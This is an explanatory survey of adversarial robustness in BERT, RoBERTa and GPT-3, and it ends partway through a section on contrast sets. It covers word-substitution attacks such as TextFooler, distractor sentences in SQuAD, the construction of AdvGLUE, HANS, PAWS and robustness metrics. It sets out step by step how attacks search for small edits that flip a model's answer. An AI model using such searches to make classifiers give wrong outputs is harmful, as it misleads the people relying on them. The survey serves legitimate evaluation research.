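# Robustness of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3 to adversarially edited examples, and the effect of model size and pre-training corpus

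## The three models and how robustness is measured

BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3 are language models, which are neural networks that learn the patterns of a language from very large amounts of text. Google released BERT in 2018. Researchers at Facebook and the University of Washington released RoBERTa in 2019; it is essentially BERT retrained on more text with a better training procedure. OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020. Each model beat earlier systems on some of the standard tests of its day, but all three have since been superseded.

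A model can score well on a standard test, whose examples come from the same source as its training examples, and still make mistakes when somebody swaps a word for a synonym, adds a negation or takes the text from a different website. Robustness is the extent to which a model keeps its accuracy under changes like these. The three models can help show whether a larger model, or one trained on more text, is more robust, because RoBERTa has nearly the same architecture as BERT but was trained on ten times as much text, and GPT-3 comes in eight sizes. However, the three models also differ in many other ways, which complicates the comparison.

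### Sizes, texts and training recipes

All three models are transformers, networks in which the representation of each word draws on other words in the input. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. Each model first learns to predict words in a pre-training corpus, a body of unlabelled text. The models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The figures below come from *BERT* by Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), *RoBERTa* by Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* by Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020).

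| | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Base 110 million; large 340 million | Base about 125 million; large 355 million | 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion |
| Pre-training text | About 16 GB: books (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words) | About 160 GB: BERT's text, plus news (76 GB), web pages shared on Reddit (38 GB) and story-like web text (31 GB) | 300 billion tokens: filtered web crawl (60%), pages linked from Reddit (22%), two book collections (8% each), Wikipedia (3%); shares rounded |
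| Training objective | Predict hidden words from both sides; judge whether one passage follows another | Predict hidden words from both sides | Predict the next token from those before it |
| Usual adaptation | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | Few-shot prompting |

The text entry for GPT-3, 300 billion tokens, is the amount the model processed in training. The full collection held about 499 billion. Brown and colleagues sampled more often from the parts they considered better, so training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the web crawl. All eight sizes of GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens.

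Between BERT and RoBERTa the text grew tenfold, but Liu and colleagues also changed the recipe:

- BERT's developers chose the hidden words in advance, in ten versions of the text. RoBERTa's training draws a new selection each time it uses a passage.
- RoBERTa drops the objective of judging whether one passage follows another, and fills each input with consecutive full sentences instead of a pair of segments.
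- BERT trained on shortened sequences for the first 90% of its updates. RoBERTa trained on full-length ones, up to 512 tokens, throughout.
- Each update used about 8,000 sequences, where BERT's used 256. RoBERTa had 500,000 updates to BERT's one million, and so processed roughly sixteen times as many sequences.
- The vocabulary grew from 30,000 to 50,000 word pieces, built from bytes instead of characters. This alone added about 15 million parameters to the base model and 20 million to the large one.
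- Liu and colleagues also retuned the learning rate and other optimiser settings.

BERT large scored 86.6% on MNLI, a standard test of inference. RoBERTa, which used a new training recipe, scored 89.0% after 100,000 updates on the same 16 GB of text that BERT was trained on. Increasing the text to 160 GB raised its score to 89.3%, and then training five times as long raised it to 90.2%.

The models also differ in how they are adapted to a task, as the last row of the table shows. In fine-tuning, Devlin and colleagues add a small output layer to the pre-trained model and adjust all its parameters on labelled examples of one task (392,000 for MNLI). Each task gets its own copy of the model. Few-shot prompting leaves the parameters unchanged. The user writes some worked examples into the input, typically 10 to 100, and adds one unanswered case for the model to complete. On multiple-choice tasks,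 the answer is the option with the highest probability under the model. Brown and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-3. A fine-tuned BERT has therefore learned from thousands of times as many examples of the task as a prompted GPT-3, and from any quirks in those examples.

### Three tasks and four kinds of test

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "The doctor mentioned the manager who ran" entails "The doctor mentioned the manager" (an MNLI example used in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020). Paraphrase detection means deciding whether two sentences have the same meaning. "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" contain the same words but have different meanings.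 Sentiment classification means deciding whether a text is favourable. A review that advises readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack is negative, but *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) reports that changing "film" to "films" in that review made a fine-tuned BERT classify it as positive.

Robustness tests alter examples like these in four ways. One invented example is the review "The film is a delight from start to finish", whose correct answer is "positive".

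| Kind of test | What the review becomes | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Label-preserving edit | The movie is a delight from start to finish. | Positive |
| Edit that changes the answer | The film is anything but a delight from start to finish. | Negative |
| Selection by a model's mistakes | I waited from start to finish for this film to bore me, and it never did. | Positive, but the model used for selection answered "negative" |
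| Ordinary change of source | This blender has been a delight since the day it arrived. | Positive |

Label-preserving edits usually come from an attack, a program that tries small edits one after another until the model's answer changes. Researchers therefore test each model on edits made for that model, unless they use a fixed collection such as AdvGLUE.

Edits that change the correct answer test for the opposite fault, in which a model keeps its answer when it should change it. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make such edits by hand, without consulting a model, to produce groups of near-identical examples called contrast sets. They describe adversarial examples as "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets. They also score consistency, which gives a model credit only when it gets every example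 in a group right. Challenge sets are similar but target a known shortcut, a rule that gives the right answer on most training examples without performing the intended task. HANS contains NLI pairs in which the two sentences share words but the first does not entail the second, and PAWS contains sentence pairs that share words but differ in meaning.

When test examples are selected because a model gets them wrong, that model is called the adversary model. For ANLI, people wrote natural language inference (NLI) examples to fool a current model, and then stronger ones in later rounds. The adversary model's score is a poor guide to such a test's difficulty, since the test consists of its failures. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) recommends against using that score to judge difficulty.

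Test examples are out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different source or process than the training examples. An ordinary change of source happens without anyone trying to make the examples hard. For instance, in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained models on short film reviews by experts and tested them on long ones by members of the public.

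### Two meanings of "filtered"

Many of these test sets are "filtered", and the word covers two operations that push scores in opposite directions.

Human validation removes edited examples if people disagree about the right answer or think the edit changed it. Morris and colleagues give an example from TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with supposed synonyms. It turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's switch from positive to negative counted as a success. When they tightened TextFooler's similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar check, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Removing bad edits makes a model look more robust, which is fair because many of its supposed errors were reasonable answers to the altered sentence.

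Adversarial filtering lowers scores by removing the examples that are easy for an adversary model. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta et al., 2020) applied it to SNLI, an NLI dataset with 550,000 training examples. The researchers trained simple classifiers on RoBERTa's internal representations of the examples, discarded the examples whose answers the classifiers predicted most reliably, and repeated this until 92,000 remained. RoBERTa scored 92.6% on the original dataset and 62.6% when trained and tested on the filtered one. BERT's score fell from 91.3% to 57.0%. The smaller training set explains little of the drop, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% with a random subset of the same size. But human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, so the remaining examples are harder for people too, and the models' drop cannot be attributed entirely to a lack of robustness.

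In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) filtered AdvGLUE's automatic edits twice. They first kept only those that fooled all three of their BERT- and RoBERTa-based models, then kept only those for which at least four of five annotators agreed on the original answer.

### Measures of robustness

The simplest measure is robust accuracy, the share of right answers on the altered test set. If that set $D'$ consists of inputs $x'$ with right answers $y'$, and $f(x')$ is the model's answer, then

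$$A_{\text{rob}} = \frac{1}{|D'|}\sum_{(x',y')\in D'} \mathbf{1}[f(x')=y'],$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), a survey, uses this definition for synthetic edits and natural changes of source alike. With $A_{\text{std}}$ for accuracy on the standard test, two further measures follow:

$$\text{robustness gap} = A_{\text{std}} - A_{\text{rob}}, \qquad \text{relative drop} = \frac{A_{\text{std}} - A_{\text{rob}}}{A_{\text{std}}}.$$

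The relative drop also goes by the name of performance drop rate, for example in *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023).

Attack success rate applies only where each altered example has an original to go with it:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{right answers that the attack turns into wrong ones}}{\text{right answers before the attack}}.$$

Figures from different papers may not be comparable. *Stability Analysis of ChatGPT-based Sentiment Analysis in AI Quality Assurance* (2024) calculates attack success rate over all test examples, including those the model got wrong before any attack, which gives a lower number. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) counts a success only if a trained detector fails to flag the edited text. For TextFooler's attack on GPT-2 XL, a predecessor of GPT-3, this stricter rule cut the rate on MNLI from 94.9% to 6%, though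 the detector had been trained on TextFooler's edits. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) still reports the basic measures (accuracy before and under attack, attack success rate and relative drop), along with the average number of queries an attack needs to succeed.

Effective robustness is less intuitive. Models that do better on a standard test usually do better on an altered one too, so a high robust accuracy may reflect nothing more than a good model. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, dealt with this by plotting the two accuracies of many image classifiers against each other and fitting a trend $\beta$ through the ordinary ones. Effective robustness is a model's height above that trend:

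$$\rho = A_{\text{rob}} - \beta(A_{\text{std}}).$$

They converted each accuracy $p$ to its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and then fit the trend as a straight line. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) applied the method to more than 350 language models in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, using fully fine-tuned models as the baseline.

The measures can rank the same two models differently. Suppose that edits lower model A's accuracy from 90% to 76% and model B's from 78% to 75%, and that no edit turns a wrong answer into a right one. Suppose also that the trend among ordinary models is a loss of exactly 1 in the log-odds of accuracy. That trend predicts 76.8% accuracy on edited examples for a model with A's standard accuracy and 56.6% for one with B's.

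| Measure | Model A | Model B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 76% | 75% | A |
| Robustness gap | 14 points | 3 points | B |
| Relative drop | 15.6% | 3.8% | B |
| Attack success rate | 15.6% | 3.8% | B |
| Effective robustness | −0.8 points | +18.4 points | B |

Taori and colleagues discuss an almost identical pair and call the model with the smaller drop more robust. That is a sensible use of the word, but A is still the better choice for work on altered text because it gets more answers right. A weak model can also have a small gap. One that guesses at random among the three NLI answers scores about 33% on both tests and has no gap. For this reason, Taori and colleagues want a training method to raise both robust accuracy and effective robustness before they call it useful.

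Effective robustness also depends on the choice of baseline. B has higher effective robustness than A under any trend that rises by more than one point between standard accuracies of 78% and 90%, but the size of its lead depends on the fitted line. That line is based on a single standard test set. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) identifies this as a problem when the models being compared were trained on different data, as BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3 were.

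## Edits meant to leave the answer unchanged

If an edit doesn't change the right answer, a model that gets the original right should also get the edited version right. Researchers have mostly tested this by swapping words, because a program can try hundreds of swaps without human help. These attacks often succeed against BERT more than 80% of the time, but many of the edits do not preserve the right answer, so the success rate may overstate how fragile BERT is.

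### How a word-substitution attack works

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, and many other attacks follow the same plan. TextFooler sends texts to a model and reads back its answers and its confidence in them, so it doesn't need access to the model's parameters.

1. **Rank the words.** TextFooler deletes each word in turn and records how far the model's confidence in the right answer falls. If $F_Y(X)$ is the confidence in the right answer $Y$ for the text $X$, the influence of word $w_i$ is $I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})$, where $X_{\setminus w_i}$ is the text without that word. If the deletion alone changes the model's answer, the score also includes the rise in confidence in the new answer. Function words such as "the" and "when" are off limits.
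2. **Propose substitutes.** Starting with the most influential word, TextFooler looks up its 50 nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place related words close together. This particular table also pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart. Neighbours with a different part of speech drop out.
3. **Check the sentence.** A separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, scores how similar the text is before and after each substitution. Candidates below a threshold drop out.
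4. **Test the model.** If any remaining candidate changes the model's answer, TextFooler picks the one that scores as most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the substitute that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

In one of the film reviews, "contrived situations" became "engineered circumstances" and "totally estranged" became "fully estranged". These edits changed the answer of an LSTM, an older kind of network.

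TextFooler cut BERT base's accuracy to between 4% and 20% on all seven datasets. On three of them, Jin and colleagues also ran a control that skipped the ranking step and replaced the same proportion of words at random positions.

| Dataset | BERT before | After TextFooler | After swaps at random positions | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (short film reviews) | 86.0% | 11.5% | 68.3% | 16.7% |
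| AG News (news topics) | 94.2% | 12.5% | 80.8% | 22.0% |
| SNLI (inference) | 89.4% | 4.0% | 59.2% | 18.5% |

Word swaps at random positions lowered BERT's accuracy by 13 to 30 points, while the swaps TextFooler chose lowered it by 75 to 85. Accuracy after an attack is therefore a worst case that a program found by searching, using an average of 166 queries for a 20-word film review and 1,134 for a longer one. It doesn't measure how often BERT fails when people happen to choose different words. BERT was also more robust than the LSTM, whose accuracy on the short reviews fell from 80.7% to 3.1%.

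Other attacks differ mainly in the second step. PWWS takes its substitutes from WordNet, a dictionary that groups English words into sets of synonyms. BERT-Attack and BAE are context-based, meaning they use BERT's ability to fill in hidden words to propose substitutes that fit the sentence. These substitutes can still change the meaning, since "good" and "bad" fit equally well in most reviews. TextBugger makes typos by inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, or replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or a lookalike, as in "fo01ish". Readers can usually work out the original word, so a typo is fairly unlikely to change the right answer.

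### Whether the edits keep the answer

A changed answer is a mistake only if the right answer has stayed the same, and the word substitutions in these attacks give reason to doubt that it has. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 swaps that PWWS made in news texts to fool a BERT classifier. Only 20% used a synonym in the right sense. Another 75% used a synonym for a different sense of the word, as if "I highly recommend it" became "I highly urge it". Among 30 candidates for a word from the vector table that TextFooler uses, on average only 0.2 were synonyms in the right sense and 1.0 in a wrong one. For candidates that BERT proposed for a hidden word, the averages were 0.1 and 0.4. Chiang and Lee used WordNet to identify synonyms, and its synonym sets are short, so some of the other candidates may be acceptable.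 But they found most of them unrelated to the original word.

The similarity checks are supposed to reject edits that change a text's meaning too much. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) found in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that TextFooler compares each new version of a text with the previous version, not the original, so small permitted changes add up. Comparing with the original instead, at the same thresholds, cut TextFooler's success rate against BERT from 85% to 25% on AG News and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews.

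Morris and colleagues' stricter version of TextFooler also has higher thresholds, and it succeeds less than 20% of the time. Most of the drop in success came from the check on word similarity. Removing that check brought the rate back up to 53–87%, while removing the grammar checker added less than two points. But the low rates probably understate BERT's weakness, because thresholds this strict also exclude some good edits. Hauser and colleagues found that people accepted some swaps with much lower similarity scores.

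The most damaging figure in this literature is their estimate that 96–99% of successful attacks on BERT are invalid. It covers four attacks: TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE. Hauser and colleagues showed people single word swaps in context, 100 for each attack, and asked whether the change preserved the meaning of the text. For TextFooler, 24% of swaps scored above "somewhat agree"; for BAE, 3% did. They then called an attack valid only if every swap in it was valid. If a share $q$ of swaps is valid and $p(i)$ is the probability that an attack makes $i$ swaps, the share of valid attacks is about

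$$\sum_i p(i)\, q^{\,i}.$$

With $q = 0.24$, an attack with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid, and an attack with three has a 1.4% chance. The very low result therefore comes mostly from multiplying the probabilities, which assumes that the swaps are independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this assumption overestimates the attacks' validity, since people are less likely to accept a sentence with several changes.

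Some attacks did much better when people judged the answer instead of the meaning. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to label reviews of up to 50 words as positive or negative. Nine attacks had edited some of the reviews to fool DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

| Text | People gave the original label |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 88.8% |
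| Edited by TextFooler | 85.9% |
| Edited by PWWS | 74.8% |
| Edited by BERT-Attack | 71.1% |
| Edited by BAE | 55.4% |

TextFooler's edits were statistically indistinguishable from unedited text. BAE's left people close to guessing, and a model's errors on them prove very little.

The two studies are compatible because a review can lose much of its meaning and remain obviously negative, so an edit may fail the first test and pass the second. Robustness here means giving the right answer, and on sentiment most of TextFooler's successes do seem to be real errors by the model. But the edited texts are often strange. Participants suspected that a computer had altered 62% of the texts edited by TextFooler, against 21% of unedited texts. A model that fails on garbled language has a different fault from one that is confused by an ordinary synonym.

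Changing one word is more likely to change the correct answer in inference than in sentiment classification. Jin and colleagues give the example of "a kid is running", which follows from a sentence about a kid in a red hat, but no longer follows when "kid" is changed to "girl". When they checked 100 SNLI edits, two judges gave the original answer 85% of the time. If 15% of the successful attacks are discarded on that basis, BERT still loses about 73 points of accuracy on SNLI, so edits that change the correct answer cannot alone explain the drop.

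These edits fool models partly because they introduce unfamiliar words. On AG News, the words that TextFooler removed appeared a median of 736 times in the training examples, compared with 18 times for their replacements. When Hauser and colleagues added random swaps of the same kind to BERT's fine-tuning data, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85% to 52% on AG News and from 90% to 30% on Yelp, with almost no change in standard accuracy.

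The edits may also be clumsy more because of word swapping itself than because of the programs that do it. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people who could only replace individual words produced text about as natural and grammatical as the programs did.

### Sentences added to distract

An attacker can avoid the problem of synonyms by leaving the original text alone and adding to it. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, did this with SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which each answer is a phrase from the paragraph. The usual score is F1, which measures the overlap between the words of the model's answer and those of the right one. Their main method, AddSent, adds one sentence to the end of the paragraph:

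1. Change the question so that it asks about something else. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. Choose a false answer of the same type as the true one, here "Central Park".
3. Combine the two by rule into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have five crowdworkers correct the grammar, and three more remove versions that are ungrammatical or contradict the true answer.

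AddSent then runs the model on every surviving version and keeps the one that hurts its answer most. A milder method, AddOneSent, picks a version at random without running the model.

Under AddSent, the average F1 of sixteen models fell from 75 to 36. Human F1 also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but Jia and Liang attribute much of that drop to scoring people on the worst of several versions of each example, which picks up ordinary mistakes. On AddOneSent, which uses one version, people scored 89.2. In a manual check of 100 errors by one model, only one added sentence could be read as contradicting the right answer. These edits leave the right answer unchanged much more reliably than most word substitutions do.

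Synonym swaps and distracting sentences also test for different faults. A model that fails on a synonym reacts to a change it should ignore. A model that is misled by a distracting sentence misses a change that matters, such as NBC in place of ABC, because so many of the other words match the question.

All sixteen models predate BERT. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, set one of them beside later results:

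| F1 on | ReasoNet ensemble (2017) | BERT base (2018) | XLNet base (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SQuAD | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| AddSent | 39 | 64 | 69 |
| AddOneSent | 50 | 72 | 77 |

BERT scored 6 points higher than ReasoNet on standard SQuAD and 25 points higher on AddSent. The table slightly overstates the progress on AddSent because it uses ReasoNet, the best 2017 model on standard SQuAD, as the baseline. Another 2017 model, Mnemonic Reader, had the best earlier AddSent score, 46.6, which was about 17 points below BERT's. Bowman compiled the figures because researchers kept citing the 2017 failures as if they applied to models with pre-training.

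BERT's score of 64 is still well below the human 79.5, and other versions of the test have been harder for pre-trained models. In *Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension* (2020), RoBERTa base scored about 81 on standard SQuAD and 45 with distractors. Further fine-tuning on examples with altered text raised the score with distractors to 79, which recovered most of the loss without a larger model or a new pre-training corpus.

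Training on one type of altered example can make a model worse on another. In *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019), BERT base scored 48.8 on distractor examples and 73.1 on synonym edits after ordinary training on half of SQuAD. Training on distractor examples raised the distractor score to 77.8 but lowered the synonym score to 26.4, because the model had learned to count small differences in wording against an answer, even when they were harmless. Training on both types raised both scores.

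### How AdvGLUE was built

By 2021 researchers had many attacks but no common benchmark, so Wang and colleagues built AdvGLUE to provide one. They started from five tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of language tests: sentiment (SST-2), duplicate questions (QQP), and three forms of inference (MNLI, RTE, and QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question). They used 14 attacks to produce 4,978 test examples.

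| Kind of edit | Attacks | Test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Changed words | TextFooler; TextBugger; BERT-Attack; SememePSO, which uses a knowledge base of word meanings; CompAttack, which combines the other kinds | 2,546 |
| Rewritten syntax | SCPN, T3, AdvFever | 672 |
| Distracting additions | StressTest, which adds phrases such as "and true is true"; CheckList, which adds random web links and user names | 1,013 |
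| Examples written by people or from hand-made templates | CheckList, StressTest, ANLI, and AdvSQuAD (Jia and Liang's sentences) | 747 |

The edits in the first two rows went through three filters. First, an edit made to fool one of three models (a fine-tuned BERT, a RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTas) had to fool the other two as well. Second, a word-level edit could change at most 15% of the words, and for rewritten syntax, the researchers kept the versions that an automatic measure scored as closest to the original. Third, at least four of five trained annotators had to give the original answer.

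About 90% of the automatic edits failed at some stage. Wang and colleagues' breakdown for the word-level attacks contradicts their abstract, where they attribute the failures to edits that change the meaning or mislead people. The figures below are percentages of all edits generated, averaged over the five attacks.

| Task | Did not fool all three models | Changed too many words | Annotators disagreed | Annotators chose a different answer | Kept |
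|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5 | 16.0 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| MNLI | 41.4 | 39.4 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| RTE | 56.0 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| QNLI | 63.6 | 18.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| QQP | 50.7 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 5.0 |

Automatic filters removed 77–85% of the edits before any annotator saw them, and many of those may have been valid, so the 90% doesn't measure how often attacks produce nonsense. The annotators' rejection rate is a better guide. They rejected 10–14% of the total, which was between half and three quarters of the edits they saw.

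Human validation raises a model's score by removing false failures. The transfer filter lowers the score because it removes every edit that BERT or RoBERTa handled correctly, including valid edits that exposed real errors in BERT but not in RoBERTa. The remaining examples caused errors in both models, so a low score on them partly reflects how they were chosen and does not mean that BERT fails on two thirds of all edited text.

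The filters may also interact. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, individual readers gave the original label to 86% of TextFooler's sentiment edits, but only 37% of the TextFooler edits shown to AdvGLUE's annotators for SST-2 passed. AdvGLUE required four votes out of five, which explains some of the difference. Another likely reason is that edits that change three models' answers are more likely to have changed the sentence's sentiment.

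Human validation did not catch every edit that changed the correct answer. One published AdvGLUE example turns "Can I learn MMA at the age of 26?" into "You can learn MMA at 24?" and pairs it with a question about learning MMA at 24. The official answer is still that the two questions differ, but the models' answer, that they are equivalent, looks right. Individual annotators agreed with the majority on 85–92% of the filtered examples, depending on the task, so that range is a more realistic ceiling for model accuracy than 100%.

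### How the models scored on AdvGLUE

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the ordinary GLUE training data and averaged its scores over the five tasks. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa from different random starting points than the copies used to select the examples. Google's T5, Microsoft's DeBERTa and ELECTRA are slightly later models. ELECTRA is pre-trained to spot words that another network has replaced.

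| Model (large versions) | GLUE | AdvGLUE | Robustness gap | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.76 | 33.68 | 52.08 | 61% |
| RoBERTa | 91.44 | 50.21 | 41.23 | 45% |
| ELECTRA | 93.16 | 41.69 | 51.47 | 55% |
| T5 | 90.39 | 56.82 | 33.57 | 37% |
| DeBERTa | 92.67 | 60.86 | 31.81 | 34% |

BERT did worse than random guessing on every task. A model with no ability would score near chance, but a new copy of BERT would score below chance if it repeated the old copy's mistakes. T5 and DeBERTa were not used to select the edits, so their lead over BERT and RoBERTa is probably larger than it would be on a neutral set.

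The comparison between BERT and RoBERTa is fairer, because the transferred edits had to fool both. RoBERTa's lead grew from 6 points on GLUE to 17 on AdvGLUE. This is evidence that RoBERTa is more robust to these edits, but it doesn't separate the effect of the larger corpus from that of the new training recipe. The lead also varied widely across attacks.

| Source of the examples | Number | BERT | RoBERTa | Gain |
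|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos (TextBugger) | 933 | 32.0 | 57.2 | 25.2 |
| Distracting sentences (AdvSQuAD) | 57 | 10.5 | 35.1 | 24.6 |
| Combined word edits (CompAttack) | 362 | 33.9 | 55.9 | 22.1 |
| Time and negation templates (CheckList) | 303 | 16.3 | 37.8 | 21.5 |
| Distracting phrases and links | 1,013 | 24.2 | 41.9 | 17.7 |
| Context-based substitutes (BERT-Attack) | 324 | 45.2 | 60.5 | 15.3 |
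| Neighbouring word vectors (TextFooler) | 431 | 42.0 | 56.5 | 14.5 |
| Rewritten syntax | 672 | 44.9 | 50.5 | 5.6 |
| Numerical reasoning (StressTest) | 194 | 23.2 | 28.4 | 5.2 |
| Knowledge-base substitutes (SememePSO) | 496 | 45.9 | 49.8 | 4.0 |
| Examples written to fool a model (ANLI) | 193 | 13.5 | 16.6 | 3.1 |

RoBERTa improved on BERT most on examples with typos. It was trained on far more web text, which contains more misspellings than books and Wikipedia do, and its vocabulary is larger and built from bytes. Either difference could explain the gain, and Wang and colleagues did not test them separately. The gain on AdvSQuAD is about as large but is based on only 57 examples, of which BERT got 6 right and RoBERTa 20. RoBERTa gained least on examples that were difficult because of their reasoning or sentence structure. On ANLI, it got six more of the 193 examples right than BERT did.

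Average scores can hide large differences between tasks, as ELECTRA's results show. Although ELECTRA had the best GLUE score in the table, it scored 8.5 points below RoBERTa on AdvGLUE. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the examples expose weaknesses shared by different kinds of model. But ELECTRA matched or beat RoBERTa on sentiment, duplicate questions and QNLI. Its entire deficit came from the other two inference tasks. It scored 23% on RTE, where guessing would give about 50%, and 15–20% on MNLI, where guessing would give about 33%.

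Special training against adversarial edits made less difference than the choice of pre-trained model. Of the three methods that Wang and colleagues tried on RoBERTa, SMART did best, raising the model's AdvGLUE average by 3.5 points, while another method lowered it by 4. SMART lowered BERT's average by 3.4 points. Wang and colleagues left prompted models such as GPT-3 to later researchers.

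## Tests on which shortcuts give the wrong answer

In standard datasets, two sentences that share most of their words usually entail each other or mean the same thing. A model can therefore score well by checking for shared words, with little attention to meaning. Challenge sets and contrast sets expose this with examples on which the shortcut fails. BERT did badly on the best-known challenge sets. RoBERTa did much better on HANS but not on PAWS, and the most likely reason is a few hundred unusual examples in the fine-tuning data.

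### HANS: inference with shared words

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS to detect three versions of the word-overlap shortcut. In an NLI example, the first text is the premise and the second is the hypothesis.

| Shortcut | Answer "entailment" whenever... | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | all the hypothesis's words are in the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
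| Subsequence | the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

McCoy and colleagues wrote 30 sentence templates and made 1,000 examples from each by filling in different nouns and verbs. The hypothesis follows from the premise in half of the templates, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. They avoided absurd hypotheses, such as "The book read the student", because a model could reject them just for being absurd. HANS combines "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label, "non-entailment".

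A BERT base model fine-tuned on MNLI scored 84% on MNLI's test set. On HANS, it scored 95–99% on examples where the premise entailed the hypothesis. Where it did not, the model scored 16% on lexical overlap examples, 4% on subsequence examples and 16% on constituent examples. It got every example wrong in which the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators".

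HANS is also harder than MNLI for people. Crowdworkers scored 76%, and three linguists scored 97%. But the crowdworkers did about equally well on examples with each correct answer (75% and 77%), so word overlap doesn't seem to explain their mistakes.

MNLI's training data does little to discourage the lexical-overlap shortcut. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training examples that support the shortcut and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model can handle them with a second shortcut about negation. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT's HANS score rose to almost 100% and its MNLI score did not fall. BERT could therefore make these distinctions, but it had not learned to do so from fine-tuning on MNLI alone.

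### PAWS: paraphrase with swapped words

"Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words, but a traveller would not confuse them. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, produced such pairs in large numbers:

1. A program labels each word or phrase in a sentence by type, such as adjective, verb or location.
2. It rearranges the sentence by swapping words of the same type, and a language model picks the most natural result.
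3. People correct the grammar or reject the sentence.
4. Five other people judge whether the two sentences mean the same thing. Pairs on which at least four agree go into the dataset.

One part of PAWS uses Quora questions from QQP. Another uses sentences from Wikipedia and adds paraphrases made by translating sentences into German and back.

BERT base scored 90.5% on QQP and 33.5% on PAWS-QQP. Only about 31% of the PAWS-QQP pairs are paraphrases, so a model that labeled every pair a paraphrase would score about 31%, only slightly below BERT, and one that labeled no pair a paraphrase would score about 69%. Accuracy between those two figures is hard to interpret, because a model can raise its score just by labeling fewer pairs as paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues also measured how well each model ranked paraphrases above other pairs, which doesn't depend on the threshold for calling a pair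 a paraphrase. BERT scored 35 on this measure, and a random ranking would score about 31.

With about 12,000 PAWS pairs added to its fine-tuning data, BERT reached 85.0% accuracy on PAWS and kept its QQP score. A simple model that ignores most word order improved only from 29.0% to 30.0%. Success on PAWS therefore requires both a model that can represent word order and training examples in which word order affects the answer.

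### Contrast sets: small edits by experts

HANS and PAWS each target a shortcut that researchers already suspected. Contrast sets can also catch unsuspected shortcuts, because their edits keep most of the original text, including any misleading cues, but usually change the right answer. Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets. Researchers who knew each dataset well, often its creators, listed the abilities it was supposed to test and edited examples from its test set with those abilities in mind. Most edits took one to three minutes.

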